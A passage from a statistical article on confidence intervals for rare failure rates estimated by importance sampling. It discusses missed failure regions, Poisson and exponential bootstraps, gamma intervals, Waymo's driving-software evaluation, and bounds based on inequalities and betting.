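where the probability is over failures under P. In the made-up model that probability stays at one in six until n reaches about 33 million, so until then the bound on the relative error is above 80%. At 33 million draws it drops to about 2%. The actual error falls much sooner, but the theorem cannot promise it.

Beh and colleagues replace the bounds with an exact condition. In a sequence of problems, the relative error of the estimate tends to zero if and only if w/(μn) tends to zero for failures drawn from P. This ratio is the amount that one such failure would add to the estimate, as a fraction of μ. For a failure outside A, it is 16,670/10,000, or 1.67. One failure in six lies outside A, and any one of these would more than double a correct estimate, so 10,000 draws are too few.

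Because D averages logarithms, it is much less sensitive than the variance to rare, very large weights. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) describes a case with infinite variance and finite D, to which the theorem of Chatterjee and Diaconis still applies. The exponential example above also has infinite variance and finite D (0.58), so its estimate converges even though its standard error is meaningless. None of these sample sizes can be computed from the draws alone, because they all depend on how failures are distributed under P.

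### Leaving out the lesser failure regions

Many rare events can happen in several separate ways, one much more likely than the others. Glasserman and Wang's *Counterexamples in Importance Sampling for Large Deviations Probabilities* (1997) is the standard warning against building the proposal around the most likely way. Bai and colleagues describe and rerun its example, which adds up m independent random amounts. Each amount is a normal variable (mean 1.5, variance 1) minus an exponential variable (mean 1). Failure means that the average is above 1.5 or below −1.5. The high side is much more likely, so the obvious proposal shifts the amounts until their average is 1.5.

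Glasserman and Wang proved that the second moment of X under this proposal tends to infinity as m grows, even though the failure rate tends to zero. The second moment grows because the rare draws that land on the low side have very large weights. Sampling the two sides separately and adding the estimates is logarithmically efficient.

The one-sided proposal did well in practice, although it is terrible by that standard. Bai and colleagues computed a 95% normal interval from 10,000 draws, repeated this 100,000 times, and counted how often the interval contained a reference value computed from millions of draws. Coverage was about 95% for m = 30, 50 and 100. None of ten million draws from the one-sided proposal landed on the low side.

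With m = 10, coverage was about 92%. The low side then contributes 0.8% of the failure rate, which is about half a standard error at 10,000 draws, and shifting a normal estimate by that much lowers coverage to 92%. Omitting the low side would matter more in a larger sample. With 160,000 draws, the standard error would be a quarter as large, so the gap would be two standard errors and coverage would be about 50%.

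The second experiment was less favourable. A random walk took ten slightly correlated normal steps and failed if it crossed a threshold at any point. This gave ten failure regions, one for each step at which the walk could be above the threshold. One proposal aimed only at the most likely region, the last step, while the other was a mixture covering all ten. The design was otherwise the same, and smaller steps made failure rarer.

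| True failure rate | Coverage, one region | Coverage, all ten regions |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.7% | 95.6% |
| 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 92.4% | 86.1% |
| 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 89.5% | 96.4% |
| 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 89.2% | 95.1% |
| 3.2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 89.7% | 90.8% |
| 3.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 91.4% | 95.1% |
| 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 93.8% | 91.7% |
| 5.6 × 10⁻²⁶ | 94.9% | 92.6% |

Coverage for the one-region proposal falls from 93% to 89%, then recovers as the omitted regions become negligible, but only at failure rates far below those an auditor of a language model is likely to measure. Including all ten regions did not guarantee good coverage either. The paper does not explain the 86.1% coverage, and chance would move that figure by only about 0.1 percentage points with 100,000 repetitions.

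Unlike in the made-up model, the sampler reached the neglected regions here. At the failure rate of 9.5 × 10⁻⁸, these regions held about 15% of the failure probability but received roughly 40 of the 10,000 draws. The low coverage is therefore more likely due to highly variable weights than to an unseen region.

The third experiment measured how often random noise makes a small neural network misread a handwritten digit. Finding the first 100 failure regions took a week, and there were probably many more. At three of the four noise levels, coverage was 87% to 89% for a proposal aimed at one region and 93% to 95% for one that used all 100. At the lowest noise level, the one-region proposal reached 94.9%, but this is weak evidence of a recovery because the reference value's margin of error was about 70% as large as that of the intervals being checked.

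### Is variance too strict a test?

Bai and colleagues conclude from these experiments that variance is too strict a criterion. The usual justification for it is Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the probability of a relative error above δ by Var(X)/(nδ²μ²). A small variance is therefore sufficient for an accurate estimate but not necessary.

As an extreme example, suppose that failure means a standard normal variable exceeds 4, and the proposal is a normal distribution centred on 4 with a standard deviation of 0.7. The variance of X is infinite, but only because of draws above 200, which the proposal produces with a probability of about 10^(−17,000). Such draws will not occur in practice, and the estimate is excellent without them.

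They propose a different criterion, probabilistic efficiency, which requires the estimate to be close to μ with high probability at a moderate sample size. A proposal that handles the main failure region well meets this criterion if the remaining failures contribute a vanishing share of μ and n draws almost never reach them. Under further conditions, the normal interval is also valid. In their random walk experiment, the draws did reach the other regions, so the second condition failed at first. Both conditions held only after they redrew the boundary of the main region to include the nearby failures.

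The argument does not apply to the made-up model, where failures outside A are always a sixth of the total. An estimate of 0.0005 may still be good enough for many decisions, but the width of the interval implies a precision of about 2%.

Bai and colleagues give an example of underestimation in which failure means that a standard normal variable is above 4 or below −4.04, and the proposal is centred on 4. Under P, a value below −4.04 is almost as likely as one above 4, but a draw from the proposal falls below −4.04 with a probability of only 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 1,000 draws, the estimate is almost certain to be about 46% too low. The auditor can't safely respond by sampling more, because Bai and colleagues' guarantee holds only for moderate n.

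An auditor who chooses the estimate with the smaller margin can pick one that misses half of the failures, as a two-sided version of their random walk shows. In the rarest case, the true failure rate was 1.90 × 10⁻⁷. A proposal aimed at only one side gave 0.94 × 10⁻⁷ with a 95% margin of 0.06 × 10⁻⁷, while one that covered both sides gave 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ with a margin of 0.24 × 10⁻⁷.

### Why diagnostics cannot find unseen failures

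Apart from the effective sample size, the simplest check on a weighted sample's reliability is the share of the estimate that comes from the largest weighted failure. A large share suggests an unreliable sample, but in the made-up model the runs with large shares are the ones whose intervals contain the true rate. The share is 0.02% in a typical run and 67% in a run with one failure outside A. If an auditor discarded every run with a share above 10% and sampled again, coverage would fall from 9.5% to practically zero.

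The Pareto tail index is a more sophisticated check. The analyst fits a Pareto distribution, a standard model for heavy tails, to the largest weights and extrapolates. A shape parameter of 0.5 or more implies infinite variance. Its true value in the exponential example is 0.6, so the check should detect the problem with enough draws. But the check works only if the tail continues smoothly beyond the largest values in the sample. In a typical run of the made-up model, all 4,500 weighted failures equal 0.00111, so there is no tail to fit and no sign of a value 9,001 times as large.

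Choi and Glynn propose a diagnostic called logarithmic relative accuracy, which describes how quickly the relative error shrinks as the sample grows. In one of their examples, failure means that the average of many standard normal steps is above 1 or below −1.2, and the proposal targets the high side. The error first shrinks as usual, then levels off until draws begin to reach the low side, when it starts shrinking again. For 20 steps, their formula gives a plateau from about 7,000 to about 10²¹ draws, with the relative error near 1%.

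The formula also covers mixtures of proposals. On this logarithmic scale, a mixture is only as accurate as its best component, so adding plain sampling to a proposal helps only once the sample is large enough that plain sampling alone would be more accurate than that proposal. Similarly, in the made-up model, a 10% defensive share of 10,000 draws finds diffuse failures no faster than 1,000 plain draws would.

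Logarithmic relative accuracy is useful for understanding a proposal, but calculating it requires knowing the complete set of failures. An auditor who may have missed a failure region doesn't know that set, so they can't use the formula to check for one.

A better formula applied to the same draws would not solve the problem. A second model could also fail on half of the cases in A but never fail elsewhere. Its true failure rate would be 0.0005, and the interval from a typical run would contain that rate. About nine in ten runs of the original model contain no failure outside A, so their data cannot be distinguished from the second model's. Any diagnostic computed from those data must give the same result for both models, although the interval contains the true rate only for the second.

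The auditor can, however, use the harmless draws to limit how large the hidden part could be. A typical run includes about 1,000 cases from outside A, none of which failed. By the rule of three, the failure rate there is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. Failures outside A could therefore add as much as 0.003 to μ, six times the reported estimate. The normal interval doesn't account for this possibility because a harmless draw affects the interval in the same way whether its weight is 10 or 0.001.

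## Intervals for a few failures with unequal weights

Many audits end with thousands of harmless draws and a handful of failures whose weights differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The estimate is the sum of those weights divided by the total number of draws. Another sample would contain a different number of failures with different weights, so an interval has to allow for variation in both. It also has to allow for failures with larger weights than any in the sample, and the available methods differ most in how they do this.

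### The compound Poisson model

If each of n draws fails with a small probability p, the number of failures approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean m = np, so the probability of k failures is about e^(−m)mᵏ/k!. If each failure also has a random weight, the total weight approximately follows a compound Poisson distribution.

Le Cam bounded the error of the Poisson approximation in 1960. *Stein's Method for Multivariate Extremes* (2013) proves his bound by pairing each draw with a Poisson variable of mean p so that the two differ with probability p(1 − e^(−p)), which is at most p². Over n draws, the number of failures then differs from a Poisson variable with probability at most np². For 10,000 draws with ten expected failures, this bound is 1%. According to *Compound Poisson Approximation via Information Functionals* (2010), the same bound holds when each failure adds a random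 amount.

In the made-up model, the approximation is excellent for failures outside region A, where np² is about one in a million. It is poor inside A, because 45% of all draws fail there. The number of those failures has a standard deviation of 50, compared with 67 for a Poisson variable with the same mean. Methods based on the Poisson model therefore overstate the uncertainty about A by about a third, but this matters little because that uncertainty is small.

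The total weight has mean m·E(w) and variance m·E(w²), where E averages over failures drawn from the proposal. Bohm and Zech (2013), in *Statistics of weighted Poisson events and its applications*, use these formulas for particle physics, where a detector misses some particles, so analysts weight each detected particle by the inverse of its detection probability. They approximate the total by a Poisson number of equally weighted events, choosing the expected number and the common weight to match the mean and variance. The equivalent number of events is (Σw)²/Σw², which is n_f from the discussion of effective sample size.

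This scaled Poisson distribution is skewed, so it fits better than a normal distribution, but it is less skewed than the true distribution. With 50 expected events and exponentially distributed weights, the true skewness is 0.30, compared with 0.20 for the scaled Poisson and zero for the normal. Bohm and Zech warn that the difference can become large when many small weights are combined with a few large ones. In the made-up model, the true skewness is 3.2 and the scaled Poisson's is 0.53.

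### The Poisson bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates how much a result would vary by resampling the observed data. The Poisson version works as follows:

1. For each observed failure, draw a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean 1.
2. Multiply each failure's weight by its count and add up the results to get a simulated total.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated totals and divide them by n.

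In *Estimating Uncertainty for Massive Data Streams*, Chamandy, Muralidharan and colleagues (2012) treat the Poisson bootstrap as a variant of the ordinary bootstrap, which draws n cases with replacement from the n observed ones. In the ordinary bootstrap, each case appears once on average, and its count is nearly Poisson. The Poisson bootstrap draws each count independently, which suited their work at Google because the data arrived as a stream and n was unknown until the end. They prove that the two bootstraps agree closely in large samples, but this gives little assurance when there are only three failures.

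Bohm and Zech illustrate the method with weights drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, with 50 expected events and an expected total weight of 25. Their sample had a total of 22.0, and the bootstrap gave a 90% interval of 16.0 to 28.5. They also describe a correction that changes the mean of the Poisson counts from 1 to a value c. For a 95% upper limit, the analyst raises c until only 5% of the simulated totals fall below the observed one, then multiplies the observed total by c. The lower limit works the same way in the other direction. The corrected interval was 16.5 to 28.9. The correction gives an exact interval when all the weights are equal.

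The bootstrap uses only the weights of observed failures. If no failures were observed, every simulated total is zero and the interval is a single point at zero. A typical run of the made-up model contains no failure with a weight of 10, so resampling that run will never produce one. Bohm and Zech's correction doesn't help, because it changes the counts but not the weights.

### The gamma interval

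Epidemiologists have the same problem with age-adjusted rates. To compare cancer rates in a young population and an old one, they weight the cases in each age group by that group's share of a standard population. A group that is common in the standard population but rare in the population under study will have few cases, each with a large weight. Fay and Feuer (1997), in *Confidence Intervals for Directly Standardized Rates*, proposed an interval that allows for an unseen case in such a group.

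The chance that a Poisson variable with mean m is at least x exactly equals the chance that a gamma variable with mean and variance x is at most m. The exact 95% limits for m after x events are therefore the 2.5th percentile of that gamma distribution and the 97.5th percentile of the gamma distribution with mean and variance x + 1. These limits are the Poisson counterpart of the Clopper–Pearson interval. The upper limit uses x + 1 because it depends on the chance of x or fewer events, which is one minus the chance of at least x + 1.

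With unequal weights, one more event could raise the total by any of several amounts. Fay and Feuer use the largest possible weight, w_max, in the hope that this always keeps the limit high enough. Let y = Σw and v = Σw², summed over the observed failures. The limits for the total are

L = v/(2y) × χ²(0.025; 2y²/v),

U = (v + w_max²)/(2(y + w_max)) × χ²(0.975; 2(y + w_max)²/(v + w_max²)),

where χ²(q; d) is the q-quantile of the chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, which need not be a whole number. L is a percentile of the gamma distribution with mean y and variance v, and U is a percentile of the one with mean y + w_max and variance v + w_max². An auditor divides both limits by n to get an interval for μ.

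If there are no failures, L is zero by definition and U is 3.69 × w_max. With a defensive mixture, w_max is at most 1/λ, so the upper limit for μ is at most 3.69/(λn). This bound is essentially the Clopper–Pearson limit for λn plain draws with no failures. For cases that did not fail, the gamma interval uses only the largest weight that any of them could have had.

Fay and Feuer's most striking example closely resembles the made-up model. It is the rate of Down syndrome among fifth or later children born in Michigan from 1950 to 1964, adjusted for the mother's age. There were 740 cases, but none among the 327 births to mothers under 20. That age group had a weight of 34.63, while no other group had a weight above 1.07. The adjusted rate was 75.5 per 100,000, and a single case in the youngest group would have raised it to 110.2. Two other methods gave 95% intervals of about 68 to 84, while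 the gamma interval was 67.7 to 188.3.

They then simulated this population, giving the youngest mothers the rate found among all mothers under 20. That group still had no cases 87% of the time. The gamma method's upper limit was never below the true rate in 10,000 repetitions, but the upper limits of the other two methods were below it in 16% and 20% of them, when the figure should have been at most 2.5%. Those limits were too low this often despite the large total number of cases, because almost all the uncertainty came from the group with no cases.

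In 500 further simulated populations with ten expected cases each, the gamma intervals remained conservative and were on average only 10% to 12% longer than the alternatives. Replacing w_max with a weighted average of the weights made coverage too low when the weights varied widely. *Efficient interval estimation for age-adjusted cancer rates* (Tiwari, Clegg and Zou, 2006) narrows the interval similarly, by adding the average weight to y and the average squared weight to v. Fay and Kim's "mid-P" version takes both limits from an equal mixture of the two gamma distributions.

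Nobody has proved that Fay and Feuer's interval always reaches its nominal level. Talih, Anderson and Parker (2022), in *Evaluation of four gamma-based methods for calculating confidence intervals for age-adjusted mortality*, report that simulations continue to support the conjecture that it does. In their tests on sparse US county data, the original interval's coverage never fell below 95%, but the coverage of three modified versions sometimes did, for rare causes of death in counties whose age distribution differed sharply from the standard.

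### Waymo's two rounds of sampling

In *Confidence Intervals for Rate Estimation with Importance Sampling in Autonomous Vehicle Evaluation*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) adapt these ideas to problems in which almost every failure may have a different weight. They work at Waymo, which runs driverless cars. Before Waymo puts a new version of its driving software on the road, it wants to know how many times per million miles the software would cause some unwanted event, such as holding up traffic. Waymo has logs of tens of millions of miles of real driving, but can simulate only some of those miles and have people review even fewer.

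The sampling has two rounds. Waymo cuts the logs into short segments, and a machine learning model gives each segment i a probability sᵢ of entering the simulation, higher for busy roads and other interesting situations. The new software then drives the chosen segments in simulation, and an automatic filter flags possible events. A second model gives each flagged event a probability hᵢ of going to a human reviewer, who decides whether the car caused the problem and whether the simulation was realistic. All the draws are independent, so a segment reaches a reviewer with probability pᵢ = sᵢhᵢ.

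The estimate is the sum of 1/pᵢ over the confirmed events. This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, which survey statisticians use when members of a population have different chances of entering the sample. A segment with a 10% chance of simulation and then a 20% chance of review has p = 0.02, so an event confirmed there counts as 50. Any true event with p > 0 contributes 1/p with probability p and zero otherwise. Its expected contribution is therefore 1, which makes the estimate unbiased. The sum needs no division by n because p already depends on the amount of sampling.

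Chen and colleagues show that the estimate has a compound Poisson distribution if the number of segments is Poisson and the segments are independent. They also assume that the automatic filter flags every true event. An event that the filter discards has p = 0 and is missing from the estimate, like a failure that the proposal can't produce. They suggest giving unflagged segments a small chance of review to relax this assumption.

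### The exponential bootstrap

Their exponential bootstrap replaces the random counts of the Poisson bootstrap with random waiting times:

1. For each observed failure, draw a number from an exponential distribution with mean 1.
2. Multiply each failure's weight by its number and add up the results. This is the simulated total for the lower limit.
3. Draw one more exponential number, multiply it by a "next weight" w*, and add it to the same total. This is the simulated total for the upper limit.
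4. Repeat 10,000 times. Take the 2.5th percentile of the totals from step 2 and the 97.5th percentile of the totals from step 3.

The auditor of a weighted mean again divides the limits by n.

The exponential numbers represent the gaps between events that arrive at random, one per unit of time on average. These gaps are exponential with mean 1, and the number of arrivals by time m is Poisson with mean m. If exactly x events have arrived by time m, then m lies between the time of the xth arrival, which is a sum of x gaps, and the time of the next, which is a sum of x + 1 gaps. When all the weights are equal, percentiles of these sums give the exact Poisson interval.

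For unequal weights, Chen and colleagues multiply each gap by the weight of its failure. They justify this with Fisher's fiducial argument, in which the observed counts are fixed and the arrival times vary. The argument provides a candidate interval but does not guarantee its coverage, which they assess by simulation.

Their derivation requires w* to be the largest possible weight, as in the gamma interval. They consider this too conservative to be useful in many applications, even with a defensive mixture. They recommend setting w* to the largest observed weight or the root-mean-square weight, √E(w²), of the failures that the sampling would produce, whichever is larger. Estimating the root-mean-square weight requires a guess about how failures are distributed, so they assume that the sampling probability p is proportional to rᵞ, where r is the chance that a segment contains a true event.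 Uniform sampling corresponds to γ = 0, and the square-root rule for the best proposal corresponds to γ = 0.5. They call higher values greedy. An analyst can fit γ to past data or set it to 0.5.

The estimate of √E(w²) uses the sampling probabilities of all simulated segments, including those with no event, so it is available even if reviewers confirm no events. In that case, the 95% interval runs from zero to 3.69 times the estimated next weight, while the Poisson bootstrap has no event weights to resample. But the extra information helps only to the extent that the assumed relation between p and r is correct.

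### Adding a type of event

Waymo reports rates for separate types of event, such as delays of under a minute and longer delays, and for all types together. The combined rate can't be lower than the rate for one type. Chen and colleagues therefore require both confidence limits to rise when positively weighted events of a new type are added, a property they call monotonicity.

The gamma interval doesn't have this property. Suppose that reviewers confirm 100 events of type A, each with a weight of 1, and one event of type B with a weight of 100. Chen and colleagues give these 90% intervals:

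| Method | Type A only (estimate 100) | Both types (estimate 200) |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, Fay and Feuer | 84 to 118 | 68 to 565 |
| Gamma, Tiwari and colleagues | 84 to 118 | 68 to 480 |
| Gamma, mid-P | 84 to 118 | 81 to 502 |
| Exponential bootstrap | 84 to 118 | 103 to 576 |

The type B event doubles y but raises v from 100 to 10,100. The gamma distribution with mean y and variance v becomes so spread out that its 5th percentile falls from 84 to 68. The exponential bootstrap (which the paper calls "weighted gamma" when weights repeat) keeps the 100 small contributions and adds a positive term to every simulated total, so its percentiles can only rise. The Poisson bootstrap's percentiles cannot fall either, for the same reason.

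An interval that lacks monotonicity is awkward but can still be valid. If the rate of type A events is at least 84, then it is true that the combined rate is at least 68, though this bound is weaker than it could be.

### Coverage in Waymo's simulations

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with a true rate of 1,000 events among about a million candidates. Candidates' scores averaged 2 for true events and −2 for false alarms, with a standard deviation of 2 in both groups. They varied the share of candidates sent for review from 0 to 5%. At 5%, uniform sampling would find 50 events on average. For each setting, they drew 10,000 samples and counted how often a 90% interval missed the true rate.

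Under uniform sampling, the Poisson bootstrap's intervals almost always missed the true value when the review budget was close to zero, because most samples contained no events. The exponential bootstrap, which is equivalent to the exact Poisson interval here, had more reliable coverage. Its intervals were wider when there were few events, but the difference shrank as the budget grew.

The next simulations used γ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. The exponential bootstrap with the recommended next weight kept close to 90% coverage in most cases, and the gamma interval with the same next weight performed similarly. The mid-P version did best at γ = 0.1 and in most cases at γ = 0.5, but covered far too little at γ = 0.9. At that value, the exponential bootstrap covered too much at the smallest budgets, then somewhat too little as the budget grew, before returning to near 90%. Omitting the largest observed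 weight when choosing the next weight often made coverage less reliable. A further simulation with two rounds of sampling gave similar results, and the Poisson bootstrap interval missed the true failure rate more than half the time at the smallest budgets.

In this comparison, the analyst knew the true γ. When Chen and colleagues assumed γ = 0.5 but sampled with γ = 0.9, the exponential bootstrap intervals missed the true value more than 35% of the time at some review budgets between 0.06% and 0.2%, against a nominal 10%. They also tried sampling rules that no value of γ describes. Coverage remained reasonable when sampling was close to the best rule for rare events but avoided the most obvious events. When sampling was much greedier than the best rule, no method worked until the budget was large. Auditors can easily make this mistake because they have an incentive to look where failures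 are most likely.

### The intervals for Waymo's own data

The real application had millions of simulations and tens of thousands of human reviews, which covered less than 1% of the candidates. Reviewers confirmed 38 events in category A, with weights from 1 to 20, and one event in category B, with a weight of 384.69. Chen and colleagues fitted γ = 0.9 to past data, which gave a root-mean-square weight of 72.75. The table shows their 95% intervals, in rescaled units.

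| Method | Category A only | Both categories |
|---|---|---|
| Gamma, estimated next weight | 135 to 507 | 103 to 2,322 |
| Mid-P gamma, estimated next weight | 141 to 468 | 134 to 2,077 |
| Exponential bootstrap | 137 to 524 | 202 to 2,379 |
| Poisson bootstrap | 134 to 344 | 157 to 1,445 |

The weights add up to 231 for category A and 615 for categories A and B together. The paper gives 385 as the combined estimate, but this is the weight of the category B event alone, and the intervals are consistent with 615. Adding that event reduces the lower limit from 135 to 103 for one gamma method and from 141 to 134 for the other.

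The true rate is unknown, so these data can't show which interval is right, but they do show how uncertain the next weight is. The category B event had only about one chance in 385 of reaching a reviewer. Without it, the overall estimate would have been 231, with a 95% interval of 137 to 524 from the exponential bootstrap. That interval allows for a next weight of about 73, but the category B event weighed five times as much. Including it raised the estimate to 615, above that interval's upper limit.

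### The made-up model again

In a typical run of the made-up model, the 4,500 failures in A have a total weight of y = 5.0, with v = 0.0056. A failure outside A would have a weight of 10, so w_max = 10. The upper gamma distribution has mean 15.0 and variance 100.0, and its 97.5th percentile is 40.0. Dividing by 10,000 gives an upper limit of 0.0040. The table compares this with the other 95% intervals. Coverage follows from the chances of zero, one, two or more failures outside A.

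| Method | Typical run | One failure outside A | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.00049 to 0.00051 | −0.0005 to 0.0035 | 9.5% |
| Poisson bootstrap | 0.00049 to 0.00051 | 0.00049 to 0.0035 | 9.5% |
| Exponential bootstrap, root-mean-square next weight | 0.00049 to 0.00052 | 0.00053 to 0.0061 | 9.0% |
| Exponential bootstrap, next weight 10 | 0.00049 to 0.0042 | 0.00053 to 0.0061 | 99.5% |
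| Gamma, w_max = 10 | 0.00049 to 0.0040 | 0.0002 to 0.0059 | above 99.9% |

The choice of next weight matters far more here than the choice between a gamma interval and an exponential bootstrap. In the third row, the auditor uses the true root-mean-square weight, which is only 0.047 because nearly all failures under the proposal come from A, and the resulting upper limit still excludes the true rate of 0.0006. An auditor who assumed γ = 0.5 would estimate the next weight at 0.0012. That assumption implies that cases outside A fail about 81 million times less often than cases inside it, whereas the actual ratio is 5,000. The proposal corresponds to γ = 1.07, which is greedier than any power rule in Chen and colleagues' simulations.

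The table also shows that the gamma interval is not monotone. Adding a failure outside A triples the estimate but reduces the lower limit from 0.00049 to 0.0002.

The auditor can check the upper limit without a compound Poisson model by bounding the two parts of the target distribution, inside and outside A, separately. None of the roughly 999 draws outside A failed, so the 97.5% Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate there is 0.0037, and such cases could contribute at most about that much to μ. Region A adds about 0.0005, so a reasonable upper limit for μ is about 0.004.

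Adding two limits that each have a 2.5% chance of being too low could raise the overall risk to 5%, so the auditor should divide the 2.5% between them in advance. Allowing 2.4% for the cases outside A and 0.1% for region A gives limits of 0.0037 and 0.0005, which add up to 0.0042. The chance that this sum is too low is at most 2.5%, whatever the true failure rates in the two parts.

The upper limit is seven times the true rate because the proposal takes so few draws outside A. Plain sampling with the same number of draws would typically give a limit of 0.0013. Drawing half the cases from P would reduce the largest weight to about 2, and the exponential bootstrap's upper limit after a run with no failure outside A would then be about 0.0012.

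The largest possible weight is useful only if the sampling scheme keeps it small. With λ = 0.5 and the token-by-token blend described earlier, 10,000 draws of 20-token outputs without a failure would give a gamma upper limit for μ of about 390, which is useless because a probability cannot exceed 1. Choosing the model once per output would lower the limit to 0.0007.

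## Intervals with a guaranteed level

The gamma interval and the exponential bootstrap have no proven coverage guarantee. When the auditor knows the largest value that X can take, several general inequalities give intervals with at least 95% coverage at any sample size, whatever the true failure rate. A defensive mixture provides such a limit, because X then always lies between 0 and 1/λ. The intervals from these inequalities are wide because they assume little about X and so must allow for very unfavourable distributions.

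### Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, state these inequalities for averages of independent variables between 0 and 1. An auditor can apply them to λX and divide the result by λ. Hoeffding's inequality then says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

μ ≤ μ̂ + (1/λ) × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

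Here δ is the accepted risk that the limit is too low, which is 0.025 for the upper limit of a two-sided 95% interval. The margin depends only on the number of draws and the largest possible weight. It has to be wide enough for the most variable X possible, which equals 0 half the time and 1/λ the other half. A sample of nearly identical values therefore gets the same margin as a very scattered one.

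Bennett's inequality uses the true variance of X:

μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2 Var(X) ln(1/δ)/n) + ln(1/δ)/(3λn).

The square-root term resembles the margin of a normal interval. The last term allows for rare, large values that skew the mean's distribution, and it shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n. But the auditor doesn't know Var(X) and can't safely substitute s² for it.

Maurer and Pontil solve this problem by bounding the error in the sample standard deviation. For X between 0 and 1/λ, the true standard deviation exceeds s + (1/λ)√(2 ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)) with probability at most δ. They substitute this into Bennett's inequality and split the risk δ equally between the two statements, which gives the empirical Bernstein bound:

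μ ≤ μ̂ + √(2s² ln(2/δ)/n) + 7 ln(2/δ)/(3λ(n − 1)).

The square root is the variance term, which the auditor computes from the data. The last term, the range term, doesn't depend on the data. Of the 7 in its numerator, 1 comes from Bennett's inequality and 6 from the possibility that s is too small. Both bounds also hold in the other direction, so subtracting the same margins from μ̂ gives a lower limit.

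### The cost in the made-up model

A typical run of 10,000 draws with λ = 0.1 has an estimate of 0.0005 and a sample standard deviation of 0.00055. The true standard deviation of X is 0.032, about 57 times as large. Maurer and Pontil's correction allows for a standard deviation of up to 0.30, so it easily covers the underestimate that makes the normal interval too narrow.

The variance term is only 0.000016. The range term is

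7 × 4.38 × 10 / (3 × 9,999) = 0.0102,

so the upper limit is 0.0107, eighteen times the true rate. The range term accounts for 95% of this limit. The lower limit is negative, so the auditor would report an interval from 0 to 0.0107. It contains the true rate in practically every run, compared with 9.5% of runs for the normal interval.

Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper limit of 0.136. Its margin would take about 500 million draws to fall to 0.0006, which is about the size of μ. The range term of the empirical Bernstein bound falls to that size after 170,000 draws. If the auditor knew the true variance, Bennett's inequality would give an upper limit of 0.0026 for the typical run, so most of the width of the empirical Bernstein interval comes from not knowing the variance.

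Plain sampling gives a narrower guaranteed interval with the same 10,000 draws. Its expected six failures give a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 0.0002 to 0.0013. The guarantee for the weighted estimate depends on the largest possible weight, so the small spread of the observed weights barely narrows its interval.

Raising λ lowers the largest possible weight and puts more draws outside region A. The table gives the empirical Bernstein upper limit for 10,000 draws.

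| λ | Largest weight | Runs with a failure outside A | Upper limit, no such failure | Upper limit, one such failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9.5% | 0.0107 | 0.0147 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 26% | 0.0039 | 0.0052 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 39% | 0.0026 | 0.0033 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 59% | 0.0017 | 0.0021 |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 1 | 63% | 0.0022 | 0.0023 |

The limit is lowest near λ = 0.9, where about a tenth of the draws go to A, close to the 7% given by the square-root rule. Even there, importance sampling improves only slightly on plain sampling.

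The last row also shows that the inequality itself raises the limit. For the same six failures, it gives 0.0023 and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.0013, because the inequality has to hold for any distribution in the range and not only for a count.

An auditor can use Clopper–Pearson with unequal weights by adding randomness. For each draw, they flip a coin that lands heads with probability λX. The overall chance of heads is λμ, so the number of heads is binomial, and dividing the Clopper–Pearson limit by λ gives a guaranteed limit for μ. With λ = 0.1, a typical run produces no heads 61% of the time. The upper limit is 0.0037 with no heads and 0.0056 with one. The interval depends partly on coin flips, which is hard to defend in a published audit. The bound that treats the inside and outside of A separately gives 0.0042 without added randomness, but A must be fixed in advance.

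### Betting against a failure rate

Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, derive intervals from a series of imaginary bets. To test whether the failure rate could be as high as some value m, the auditor starts with one unit of money and bets that the draws will average less than m. Before each draw, the auditor chooses a stake c. After it, their wealth is multiplied by

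1 + c(m − X).

A harmless draw has X = 0 and increases the wealth slightly, while a failure with a large weight can reduce it sharply. The stake can be at most 1/(1/λ − m), so even the largest possible weight can't push the wealth below zero.

If the true rate is exactly m, the factor averages 1 whatever the stake, so the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is then at most δ, by Ville's inequality. With δ = 0.025, the auditor rules out m once the wealth reaches 40. The auditor plays this game for every possible m, using the same draws, and the smallest value ruled out is the upper limit. Bets that the draws will average more than m give the lower limit in the same way.

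Two simple strategies show how the stake matters in the made-up model, again with 10,000 draws and λ = 0.1:

| Stake | Upper limit, typical run | After one failure outside A |
|---|---|---|
| Largest allowed | 0.0042 | all money lost |
| Half the largest | 0.0079 | 0.0093 |

Betting the maximum gives a good limit if no failure outside A occurs. If one does, the auditor loses everything and can't rule out any further values. Betting half the maximum is safer, since the same failure only halves the wealth. Both of its limits are below the empirical Bernstein limits of 0.0107 and 0.0147. The auditor must choose each stake before seeing the draw, but can base it on all earlier draws. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop strategies that do this and use a different stake for each m.

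They report that betting intervals are much narrower than Hoeffding and empirical Bernstein intervals in simulations. Their opening illustration uses draws from a smooth distribution with a mean of 0.25, which is easier than a problem where one draw in 100,000 accounts for nearly all the variance. Every betting strategy needs many draws when the maximum weight is large. With λ = 0.1, a harmless draw can raise the wealth by a factor of at most about 1 + m/10, so ruling out even a rate of 0.001 takes at least 37,000 draws.

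### Validity under continuous monitoring

An ordinary 95% interval is valid for one sample size chosen in advance. If an auditor keeps drawing indefinitely and recomputes a normal interval after each draw, one of the intervals will eventually exclude the true rate, even if the data are well behaved. A **confidence sequence** is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true rate.

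The betting intervals have this property because Ville's inequality bounds the probability that the wealth ever reaches a given threshold. The auditor can therefore watch the upper limit and stop as soon as it is low enough, or add draws after a disappointing result. In a typical run of the made-up model, an auditor betting half the maximum can rule out a failure rate of 0.01 after about 7,800 draws and stop there.

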